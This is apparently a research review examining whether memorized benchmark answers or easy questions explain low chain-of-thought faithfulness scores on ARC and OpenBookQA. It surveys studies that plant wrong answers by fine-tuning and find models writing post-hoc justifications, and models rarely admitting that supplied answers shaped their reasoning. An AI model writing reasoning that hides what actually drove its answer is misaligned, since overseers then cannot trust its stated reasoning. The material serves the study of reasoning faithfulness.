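| CoDeC | Probabilities for each token of the question | Familiarity with the dataset | Varied datasets or heavy training for chat |
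| Activation probe | Internal activations | Possible traces of familiarity | Differences in date, topic or style |

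## Does remembering an answer make the written reasoning post-hoc?

Remembering an answer can make a model's written reasoning look irrelevant in a truncation test. In experiments on mathematics, one model gave the same answer with and without reasoning 50% of the time on problems from its training data, compared with 34% on similar problems with new numbers.

No published study seems to have made this comparison on ARC or OpenBookQA. The closest evidence on ARC comes from researchers who trained models to remember wrong answers. The models nearly always gave these answers when they had to respond immediately, but they gave a different answer to many of the questions after reasoning. A remembered answer can therefore lower a truncation score even if the model could have answered without it.

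### How a remembered answer affects a truncation test

Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to the OpenBookQA heat question is the steel spoon. It picks the spoon whether the experimenters remove all of its reasoning or restore one, two or three sentences. The answer never changes, so this question adds nothing to the AOC. A model that had to guess at first might change its answer after writing that metals conduct heat, which would raise the AOC.

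Both models may pick the spoon after the full reasoning. So if a model has memorized more answers from one set of questions than from another, the two sets can give the same accuracy with reasoning but different truncation scores.

A low score doesn't show that the model relied on its memory, though. It might have worked out the answer from what it wrote about steel even if it had never seen the question. In that case, either memory or reasoning is enough to produce the answer, so removing the reasoning doesn't change it. Truncation can show that the answer was available in advance, but not that the model wrote the steps to fit it.

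*LogitTrace* (2025) describes a case that looks more like reasoning built around a memory. A model received only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the correct answer with a full chain of thought. It had probably recalled the problem, since the keywords gave it little to reason from. But this is a single example, and the model may have remembered a worked solution along with the answer. ARC's files contain no worked solutions, so a model that memorized an ARC item from them would have to produce the reasoning itself.

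A chain of thought is unlikely to reveal that the model remembered the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave ten reasoning models a set of short problems along with the correct answers. Average accuracy was 85%, compared with 28% without the answers, but the models mentioned the supplied answer in only about 20% of cases. The rate ranged from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for a version of Grok 3 Mini. Models would probably mention a memorized answer even less often, because they can refer to an answer in the prompt but may be unable to tell that an answer came from a particular question in their training data.

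### Planting wrong answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Reasoning or Retrieval?*, 2025) tested whether memory affects the answer a model gives after reasoning. They planted false memories in 11 open reasoning models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly. They then took the wrong option to which the model gave the highest probability and fine-tuned the model for eight passes to associate the question with that option. Then they asked the question again and let the model reason before answering. Because the model had originally answered correctly, a switch to the planted option is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the change.

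In a separate test, the researchers changed the model's reasoning without altering its memory. They took the chain of thought it had written, added a misleading cue such as a statement that a reliable expert suggests option B, and had the model continue from there.

Let $y'$ be the model's final answer, $y_t$ the planted answer, $y_r$ the answer that the cue suggests, and $c'$ the answer that the model's new reasoning supports. The study's three rates are

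$$\text{T-PSR} = P(y' = y_t), \qquad \text{R-PSR} = P(y' = y_r), \qquad \text{PER} = P(c' = y' = y_t)$$

T-PSR, the retrieval perturbation success rate, is the share of questions on which the planted answer appears. R-PSR, the reasoning perturbation success rate, is the share on which the model follows the cue. PER, the post-hoc explanation rate, is the share on which the model gives the planted answer and its reasoning also supports that answer.

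The planting worked well on ARC, where models answering without reasoning gave the planted answer on 95% of ARC-Easy questions and 90% of ARC-Challenge questions. These percentages may come from only about 40 questions each, since the study's figures for all 11 question groups are multiples of 2.5%. The researchers also report results for reworded questions, but these are identical to the original results in every group. They say they used 50 questions per group, which could not produce a figure such as 97.5%, so the results for reworded questions are probably a mistake.

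The models still gave some of the planted answers after reasoning. T-PSR and R-PSR were both above zero on every dataset, including the two ARC sets. One ARC-Challenge question asks which feature distinguishes prokaryotic cells (such as bacteria) from eukaryotic cells (such as those of animals and plants). Before the fine-tuning, the smallest model correctly chose size differences after a long, confused chain of thought. Afterward, it wrote a shorter argument for plasma membranes, dismissed size, and said it was "pretty sure". The argument was wrong because both kinds of cell have plasma membranes, but nothing in it indicates that the model had been trained to give this answer.

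The effect varied with the subject and the model:

- On mathematics and logic questions, models gave the planted answer less often than on other subjects, and also followed the misleading cue less often.
- Larger models gave fewer planted answers, followed fewer cues and wrote fewer justifications for planted answers.
- Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, were more susceptible to both changes than models trained with reinforcement learning. They also justified planted answers more often.

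The difference between subjects suggests that experiments on mathematics may underestimate the effect of memory on science questions. The difference between training methods is harder to interpret because most of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 also came from different families than the others.

A high PER is weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning than its name suggests, because the fine-tuning might have led the model to write incorrect reasoning about cells, and the model might then have taken its answer from that reasoning.

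To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran a test similar to a truncation test, giving the fine-tuned model its own reasoning one step at a time and measuring how strongly it favored each answer. In two of the four examples they show, the planted answer led throughout, as we would expect if the reasoning were post-hoc. In the other two, the model strongly favored the planted answer at first, but its preference weakened as it read more of its reasoning, and it came to favor the original answer.

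The last two examples show that a remembered answer can also raise a truncation score. If a model remembers a wrong answer and then reasons its way to the right one, its answer changes. Copies of benchmark questions usually come with the right answer, so contamination should mostly lower the score.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of an 8-billion-parameter model involved in this competition. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and identified the 5% whose activity best predicted whether the planted answer would appear. When they replaced these heads' activity with that from the original model, the original answer returned in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. These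 heads evidently controlled the effect of the fine-tuning on the mathematics and logic questions. A model may not store answers from ordinary web text in the same way.

The study's design limits what it can show about the 2023 faithfulness tests. Eight deliberate passes at the end of training are much more likely to produce memorization than a few web copies, and the researchers chose a small batch size to strengthen the effect. On the other hand, a planted wrong answer competes with whatever else the model has learned, while a remembered right answer usually agrees with it.

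Restricting the test to questions that each model first got right makes planted answers easier to recognize, but it leaves out the questions on which memory would help most. The models were also poor at answering without reasoning. In a check for side effects on other subjects, their accuracy was 26% without reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 71% with it. Both figures were the same before and after the fine-tuning, to within half a point. Without reasoning, the models therefore had little ability to reach an answer that could compete with a planted one, whereas the Anthropic assistant in the 2023 tests could already answer most ARC questions without reasoning.

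### When memory and reasoning point to different answers

Wang and colleagues also combined the two changes. They gave a fine-tuned model the original chain of thought with a misleading cue at the end. The cue suggested the planted answer in some runs and a different wrong answer in others. In the latter runs, the model could follow the cue, give the planted answer or keep its original one.

A conference poster by Wang and colleagues illustrates the conflict with a question about the name for a section of computer memory that holds data such as a character string. The model favors "stack" from memory but rules it out when reasoning and arrives at "buffer", the right answer, and it could give either one as its final answer.

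The clearest figures come from 400 questions that called for short written answers instead of multiple choice. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave a wrong answer that the researchers had planted or suggested.

| Model | Planted answer only | Cue only | Both, same answer | Conflict: followed cue | Conflict: gave planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
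| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.5 | 35.2 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

With only the planted answer, the models avoided it on 68% to 90% of questions. They gave the wrong answer more often when memory and the cue agreed than with either alone. This suggests a model can use both at once, so remembering an answer doesn't necessarily make the reasoning irrelevant.

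In three of the four conflicts, the cue had more influence than the planted answer. The exception is R1-Qwen-7B, whose result looks suspicious because its rate of planted answers almost doubled, from 29.2% to 55.2%, when a cue pointed to something else. On mathematics and logic questions from MMLU, the same model followed the cue 76.2% of the time and gave the planted answer only 5.9% of the time. The two conflict figures in its row may have been swapped, which would explain both the increase and why this model differs from the other three.

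Even without that row, the balance depends on the questions. On the MMLU mathematics and logic questions, R1-Llama-8B followed the cue and gave the planted answer almost equally often, at 37.8% and 38.1%. Written reasoning does not override memory at a single rate that could be applied to ARC.

### The Zero-CoT Probe

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined cases where the remembered answers are right. Their Zero-CoT Probe makes a model answer without writing out its reasoning first, both on questions it may have seen and on matched new ones. If the model does better on the questions it may have seen, it has probably memorized some of the answers.

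For each old problem, a language model writes a new version with a different story and numbers of similar size but the same solution steps. One original problem is to find the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. The new version has 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. Two other language models must both mark each new problem and its solution as correct.

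The researchers force an immediate answer from an open model by beginning its response with words that introduce the final answer. They then measure accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. They also measure how often the immediate answer matches the one the model gives after full reasoning, which they call consistency. This is the same-answer rate of the truncation test.

Lan and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, on the training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. Both models' developers had confirmed training on these questions. For comparison, the researchers used GSM1k, which came out too late for either model to have been trained on it. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded versions of half the questions in a set covering physics, chemistry, business and finance.

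| Model | Questions | In training data? | Same-answer rate, new versions (%) | Same-answer rate, original questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | Yes | 21.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | Yes | 18.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | Yes | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | Yes | 33.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | No | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | No | 22.0 | 23.0 |
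| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Science and finance, trained half | Reworded | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Science and finance, other half | No | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The same-answer rate was 8 to 17 points higher on the original GSM8K and MATH questions than on the new versions, but there was no such gap on GSM1k. The GSM1k percentages fit a sample of about 200 questions better than the 500 the paper states, so the GSM1k comparison could have missed a small gap. That comparison still makes it unlikely that the new versions were simply harder.

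With full reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 95.8% of the original GSM8K questions right and 96.2% of the new versions. Without reasoning, it got 45.8% of the originals and 33.4% of the new versions. Reasoning therefore seemed to add 50 points on the originals and almost 63 on the new versions. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* warns more generally that contamination distorts the measured effect of a reasoning method.

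These results partly support the memorization explanation. Training on a question can make a model's answer depend less on its written reasoning, even though its accuracy with reasoning stays the same. A researcher who saw only the truncation scores might conclude that the model reasons less faithfully on the old questions, when the difference comes from having been trained on them.

The gap was largest without any reasoning. Lan and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between seen and new questions shrank as they restored more of the chain of thought. If the 16.6-point gap in the same-answer rate on MATH also shrank steadily to zero, it would lower the AOC by about

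$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.166 \approx 0.08$$

Comparisons with the new versions may understate the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on half of the science and finance questions, its same-answer rate was 19.6% on new versions of the trained questions and 16.4% on new versions of the others. If the two halves were equally difficult, the fine-tuning probably raised the rate on new versions of the trained questions too, perhaps because they follow the same steps as the originals. Comparing the original questions in the two halves gives a gap of about 8 points instead of 5.5. A similar experiment with Olympiad problems gives 11 points instead of 5. Some of this extra effect could come from learned methods rather than remembered answers.

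Rewording the original questions removed only about a third of the gap. On MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-Math's same-answer rate was 46.0% after rewording, still 12 points higher than on the new versions. Memorized answers can therefore affect a truncation test even if the experimenters rephrase every question.

Qwen2.5-Math's developers deliberately trained it on the MATH problems, but about half of its answers to the original questions changed when the researchers removed the reasoning. So the model either had not memorized many of the answers or could not produce them without reasoning.

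The gaps were much smaller on the public test questions of GSM8K and MATH, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. For four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, seven of the eight differences in the same-answer rate were below 2.5 points. The other was 6.9 points, for GPT-4o on MATH (39.8% compared with 32.9%). Exposure to copies of ARC and OpenBookQA test questions on the web is probably more like this situation than like deliberate training on GSM8K.

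Lan and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as a contamination confidence, which they calculate from the p-value $p$ of the difference between original and new questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{1+B}$$

This applies when $p$ is below about 0.37. For larger values they set $C$ to 0.5, meaning no evidence. A p-value of 0.01 gives $B \approx 8$ and $C \approx 0.89$. $C$, which they call a probability of contamination, is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because it is calculated from a prior probability of 0.5 and the largest value of $B$ that the p-value could justify.

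The same-answer rate also needs a large sample. For a model that had trained on reworded versions of all the Olympiad problems tested, the confidence was only 0.59 with 500 problems, but 0.99 with 1,000. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a study using this measure on it could easily miss moderate memorization.

### Immediate answers that come from calculation

A model can also give the same answer with and without written reasoning because it solves the problem internally. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to distinguish this from memorization in three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They chose school mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each.

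In English, the models still gave the old answer on 27% to 32% of the changed problems when they answered immediately, and on 16% to 25% when they could write out their reasoning. The study's figures are upper limits on memorization because about 10% of the changes left the correct answer the same, and a model can also reach an old answer through a calculation error.

Most of the immediate answers changed to fit the new numbers or were wrong in a new way, so memory of the old answer cannot explain them. Given ten attempts, the models also answered between 70% and 86% of reworded English problems correctly without reasoning. This is consistent with the models calculating silently, though Lan and colleagues' results show that models can also recall remembered answers after a problem is reworded.

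A high same-answer rate on ARC is even harder to attribute to memorized answers, because a model may need only one fact to answer a science question immediately. The mathematics studies can't show how often memorization is responsible for such answers.

### Why inserted mistakes may give a different result

Truncating the reasoning doesn't add anything that contradicts a remembered answer, but inserting a mistake can. On the heat question, for example, the experimenters might insert the claim that cotton conducts heat better than steel. The model might then write that the cotton hat would let the most heat through. When it has to choose an answer, its written reasoning supports the hat, but the answer it remembers is the spoon.

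The conflict runs show that text in the chain of thought can override a memory planted by eight passes of training. *From Reasoning to Answer*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. These models pay substantial attention to the reasoning when they produce an answer, and changing the internal activity that corresponds to the reasoning can change the answer.

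A memorized item should lower a truncation score more reliably than a mistake-insertion score, because the answer stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut off but may still change when a mistake is inserted. The difference depends on how often the model follows its written reasoning rather than its memorized answer, which varied widely between the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Memory could also help a model recover from a mistake. A model that favors the spoon from the start may correct reasoning that leads toward the hat, or it may ignore that reasoning and pick the spoon anyway. Either would lower the mistake-insertion score. Larger models followed misleading cues less often, so the 175-billion-parameter assistant in the 2023 tests may have been harder to mislead than the models in these experiments.

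A misleading cue names a wrong answer but leaves the earlier reasoning in place, so a model can keep its original answer by relying on that reasoning. An inserted mistake changes the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues therefore treat an unchanged answer after a cue as a sign that the model relies on its own reasoning, whereas in the mistake-insertion test an unchanged answer counts as evidence that the reasoning did not matter. An expert's opinion leaves a calculation intact while a wrong number changes its result, which may be why mathematics questions appear resistant to cues in one study and highly sensitive to inserted mistakes in the other.

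In the 2023 tests, inserting mistakes gave scores 0.05 to 0.08 higher than truncation did on the three science sets. If the mistakes had often overridden remembered answers, we would expect a larger difference there than on the other tasks, where it was 0.05 to 0.11. The mistakes evidently rarely overrode whatever determined the assistant's answers to the science questions. That could have been a firm memory of the question or firm knowledge of the fact, since a false claim about cotton conflicts with both.

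Both tests may also change the process they are meant to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues, in *Schrödinger's CoT*, argue that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought alters that effect. A model that has to answer without its usual reasoning may rely on memory more than it normally would. The same-answer rate would then measure how often memory can supply the answer, which may be more often than the model uses memory when it reasons as usual.

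## Can easy questions explain the low scores without memorization?

Easy questions could produce the low scores on ARC and OpenBookQA even if the model had memorized none of the answers. A model that knows metals conduct heat can pick the steel spoon immediately, even if it has never seen the question, so its written reasoning has little effect on the answer. On the eight tasks in the 2023 tests, the better the assistant did without reasoning, the less its answers depended on reasoning (correlation about −0.94).

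This doesn't rule out memorization, because remembering the answers also makes questions easy. Better evidence comes from newly generated addition problems, since models can't have memorized most of them. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often when these problems were easier, so easy questions can produce the pattern without memorization. No one seems to have published the same test with new science questions.

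### How closely the scores follow accuracy

No-CoT accuracy is a simple measure of how easy questions are for a model. Across the eight tasks in Lanham and colleagues' results, it ranges from 28% on AQuA to 96% on ARC-Easy, while the truncation AOC falls from 0.44 to 0.02.

Let $a_i$ be the accuracy on task $i$ and $u_i$ its AOC. Their averages are $\bar a = 66.75$ and $\bar u \approx 0.149$, and the correlation is

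$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(u_i-\bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}} = \frac{-20.96}{\sqrt{3733.5 \times 0.1329}} \approx -0.94$$

AQuA contributes more than half of the correlation's numerator, but the correlation is still −0.95 without it. The mistake-insertion scores also give −0.95. The accuracy gained from reasoning is a much less reliable predictor of the AOC, with a correlation of 0.72 across all eight tasks but −0.10 without AQuA.

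The AOC scores on the science sets are not unusually low given the assistant's accuracy on them. A straight line through the other five tasks reaches an AOC of zero at an accuracy of about 82%, which is the assistant's accuracy on OpenBookQA. All three science sets score slightly above zero, so none falls below the line, and memorization isn't needed to explain their low scores.

However, memorization wouldn't necessarily produce such a gap. The Zero-CoT Probe found that, on mathematics problems, memorization raises both accuracy without reasoning and the same-answer rate. A question set could therefore fall at the low end of the line because of knowledge, memorization or both.

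Part of the correlation is also simple arithmetic, because two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question must match. If a model gets a share $a_0$ right without reasoning and $a_1$ right with it, its same-answer rate $s_0$ must satisfy

$$s_0 \ge a_0 + a_1 - 1$$

On ARC-Easy, where both accuracies are 96%, at least 92% of the answers must match, so the assistant could hardly have scored much above zero, regardless of how it reached its answers. The minimum match is 78% for ARC-Challenge and 66% for OpenBookQA. AQuA has no minimum because its two accuracies add up to less than 100%.

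### Confident wrong answers

Reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the assistant's answers on OpenBookQA, so more than 90% matched, which is above this minimum. Both answers can have been right on at most 82% of the questions, so the assistant must have given the same wrong answer twice on at least 8%. Neither memory of the correct answers nor knowledge of the relevant facts can explain those cases.

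A model's confidence in its first answer may explain them better. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this confidence in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If $P_i$ is the probability a model gives to option $i$ of $n$ before reasoning, their measure of uncertainty is

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

This measure of uncertainty is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it finds all the options equally likely. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, Mistral-7B's confident answers tended to stay right or wrong after it reasoned, while its uncertain answers changed more often. When it was confident, it also wrote shorter reasoning that more often supported its original answer.

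This may be why TruthfulQA has a lower AOC than expected from the assistant's accuracy on it. The assistant got only 59% of the questions right without reasoning. A line fitted to all eight tasks gives an AOC of about 0.19 at that accuracy, but the actual AOC was 0.11. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so the assistant may have been confident in many of its wrong answers.

Wan and colleagues also found that relevant facts alone can improve immediate answers. When they added the necessary facts to questions from StrategyQA, a set that requires background knowledge, the three models' accuracy without reasoning rose by 12 to 14 points. With those facts supplied, reasoning still added 3 to 7 points.

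Wan and colleagues did not test ARC or OpenBookQA. In their tests, reasoning raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points on AQuA and changed it by −1 to 5 points on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

### Model size and addition problems

Lanham and colleagues also compared assistants of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, using only the same-answer rate. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest one. On six of those, including all three science sets, it did so more often than any other model. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so the researchers suspected that these models weren't capable enough to use it.

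These results fit both explanations. Larger models learn more science, and in the experiments with planted test questions, they also needed fewer copies of a question to memorize its answer.

Lanham and colleagues then generated addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. The model had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, as in 264 + 964, and write the total instead of choosing from options. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and it was higher for easier versions at any given size.

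Memorization can't explain most of this pattern. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model may have memorized many of their sums. But there are about 66 million ordered sequences of four two-digit numbers, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ of eight. A model must calculate nearly all of these longer sums, and it can do so internally more often when there are fewer numbers to add.

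The addition results show that easy questions can cause post-hoc reasoning without memorization, but they don't show how much easiness contributes to it on ARC. Adding numbers internally is also different from recalling that metals conduct heat.

AQuA and LogiQA are another argument against a simple memorization account, because both were public before the 2023 tests and the assistant still did poorly on them without reasoning. AQuA has five options, so a model that remembered a share $m$ of the answers and guessed the rest would score $m + 0.2(1-m)$. An accuracy of 28% gives $m = 0.10$, so the assistant would have remembered only about a tenth of the answers even if memory explained all of its success above chance. The same calculation gives a remembered share of about 23% for LogiQA, which has four options.

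The assistant therefore did not memorize most of a question set just because it had been public for several years. The science questions could still have had more copies online. But MMLU and HellaSwag had similar no-CoT accuracies and the same AOC, even though their numbers of copies in DCLM-baseline differed greatly. This favors easy questions over memorization as the explanation for the low scores.

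Lanham and colleagues also considered whether reasoning mattered more on AQuA and LogiQA simply because logical problems make it clearer which answer follows from the reasoning. They doubted this because models of different sizes gave different results on the same questions.

### The replication on open models

Bentham and colleagues repeated the size comparison with three families of open models: Llama 2, Pythia and Google's FLAN-T5, which included the related FLAN-UL2 as its largest model. The Llama 2 results for the science sets and the two contrast cases are below.

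| Task | Same-answer rate, 7B / 13B / 70B (%) | Accuracy without CoT, 7B / 13B / 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 76 / 83 / 92 | 75 / 84 / 92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67 / 71 / 76 | 58 / 63 / 77 |
| OpenBookQA | 62 / 67 / 74 | 59 / 64 / 75 |
| LogiQA | 52 / 52 / 58 | 36 / 40 / 44 |
| AQuA | 46 / 40 / 39 | 22 / 21 / 26 |

On the science sets, the same-answer rate and accuracy rose together. On AQuA, accuracy without reasoning stayed close to chance and the same-answer rate fell slightly. These results again fit both explanations, because a larger Llama 2 model could have learned more facts or memorized more questions.

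The smallest Pythia models complicated the comparison because they tended to favor one letter. The 70-million-parameter model scored 100% on TruthfulQA without reasoning because the correct answer in the original files was always A. After the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again without reasoning, with the options in a different order. Let $U$ be the ordinary same-answer rate and $N$ the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter in both orders. The corrected score is

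$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

A model that always picks A has $U = 1$ and $N = 1$, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always picks the right option changes its letter whenever that option moves. With four options in random order, the right one stays in place about a quarter of the time, so $N$ is about 0.25 and the corrected score is about 4. The corrected score is therefore a ratio rather than a percentage of unchanged answers.

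Accuracy with reasoning explained almost none of the variation in the scores before the correction ($R^2 = 0.025$) and 74% of it afterward ($R^2 = 0.740$). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate at which answers change is a poor measure of faithfulness, because it would imply that a model automatically becomes less faithful whenever it becomes more accurate.

The correction itself probably creates some of this relationship. A more accurate model tends to follow the right option when its position changes, which lowers $N$ and raises the corrected score. But Bentham and colleagues also used a simpler method that doesn't divide by $N$. They shuffled the options differently for the answers with and without reasoning, and found an even higher $R^2$ of 0.862. As with Lanham and colleagues' results, some of the relationship is still unavoidable, because the two answers must match when both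 are correct.

Some of the FLAN-T5 results also look wrong. The models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have identical results on ARC-Easy: 28.41% without reasoning, 25.84% with it, and a same-answer rate of 62.04%. The researchers may have tested the smallest model three times by mistake. The Llama 2 results have no duplicates like this and are better evidence about ARC.

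Bentham and colleagues suggest that larger models may already store the information from the reasoning steps in their weights and use it without writing it out. For the heat question, a model could combine the facts that steel is a metal and that metals conduct heat before it writes anything. This is close to the explanation that the questions are easy, although a memorized question and answer would also be stored in the weights. The researchers propose looking for the stored information behind each step and changing it to see whether the answer changes, but they did not run this experiment.

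Experiments on addition problems only partly reproduced the 2023 results. Among the Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model relied most on its reasoning for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the same-answer rate didn't rise steadily with size. Three model sizes may be too few to reveal the effect of difficulty.

### When the question is enough

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, describes two ways in which tests that corrupt written reasoning can give misleading results. One is the question-solvability confound, which occurs when a model can answer from the question alone. If $A_{\text{chain}}$ is its accuracy with the reasoning and $A_{\text{question}}$ its accuracy without it, the confound is present when

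$$A_{\text{chain}} - A_{\text{question}} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. An unchanged answer then reveals nothing about whether the steps would have been sufficient or useful, because the model didn't need them. Garcia recommends interpreting the effect of a corruption only if the reasoning significantly improves accuracy.

In the 2023 tests, reasoning improved accuracy by less than 3 points on each of the science sets, so this confound likely applies to them, whatever made the questions answerable without reasoning. For comparison, Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of Garcia's GSM8K problems right from the question alone and 97% with a correct chain of thought.

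A small improvement in accuracy is an imperfect warning sign. Garcia's rule would exclude LogiQA, where reasoning hardly improved the assistant's accuracy but clearly affected its answers.

The other confound is that chains of thought for GSM8K often end by stating the answer, in a sentence such as "The answer is 24." When Garcia corrupted the last third of these chains, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the final answer sentence but kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original drop evidently came from the stated answer.

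Garcia also combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer sentences. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right.

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

The stated answer mattered far more than the steps before it. The answer's position also mattered, since Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer on 59% of problems when it came at the end of the reasoning, but on only 2% when it came before the question.

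This weakness fades in larger models. When the reasoning ended with the wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 models followed it on 6% of problems at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model was still 8.5 times as sensitive to corruption of the last third of the reasoning when that part stated the answer as when it didn't. This difference had disappeared at 32 billion parameters.

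The placement of the stated answer can't explain why truncation had so little effect on ARC, because the assistant still gave the same answer when all of the reasoning, including the stated answer, was removed. Placement could make AQuA's score look higher, because removing the last sentence often removes the answer the assistant would otherwise copy. In the mistake-insertion test, the assistant writes a new ending after the mistake, so it normally has a new stated answer to follow. A low score there suggests that the new reasoning usually led back to the original answer.

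Garcia mostly gave ready-made chains of thought to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, whereas in the 2023 tests Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter assistant continue its own reasoning. Garcia tested mainly mathematics and 150 commonsense questions, and leaves ARC-Challenge for future work. Garcia's attempt to reproduce Lanham and colleagues' method used GSM8K, which was not one of their eight tasks.

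Garcia also stopped models while they were writing their own reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B got 1.5% of the problems right immediately, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 56% after finishing its reasoning. On difficult problems like these, the model's answer does seem to develop during the reasoning.

### Answering from the options alone

Some ARC questions may be easy because the options give the answer away. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes experiments in which models answered ARC questions from the options alone, with and without reasoning.

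Even with the question hidden, models kept the same answer after reasoning much more often than chance would predict. So a model can have a high same-answer rate without the question or any facts that depend on it. It might choose a steel spoon before and after reasoning because the spoon is the odd one out.

Lanham and colleagues always showed the assistant the question in the 2023 tests, so it is unclear how much such clues helped. Answering correctly from the options alone wouldn't rule out memorization, because a model might recognize the options from a copy of the test. Testing with new questions whose options are written in the same way would help distinguish the use of clues from memorization.

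### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's activations before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows logically, whether a social action is acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

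For each task, they recorded the activations just before the reasoning on 500 training questions. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" ($\mu_{\text{yes}}$) and those it answered "no" ($\mu_{\text{no}}$), then calculated the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They used the similarity between $w$ and the activations on a new question to predict the model's final answer. They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

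| Task | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Gain from CoT (points) | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 85.8 | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Sports | 72.2 | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 9.7 | 0.748 |

The final answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where models did best without reasoning. Cox and colleagues then added $w$ to the activations or subtracted it from them while the models wrote their reasoning. This changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a sports question switched its answer after writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

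The experiment shows that $w$ can influence the answer, but not necessarily that the model had decided on an answer before reasoning. The researchers changed the activations throughout the reasoning, so they may have changed the answer by changing what the model wrote.

A model that can answer early can still change its answer later. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism questions, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. Likewise, a model that can answer a science question immediately might keep its answer when the reasoning is truncated but change it when the reasoning contains a convincing mistake.

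*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easier and harder questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers predicted each model's final answer at different points in its reasoning in three ways: from its activations, by making it answer early, and by asking another language model to judge from the text alone.

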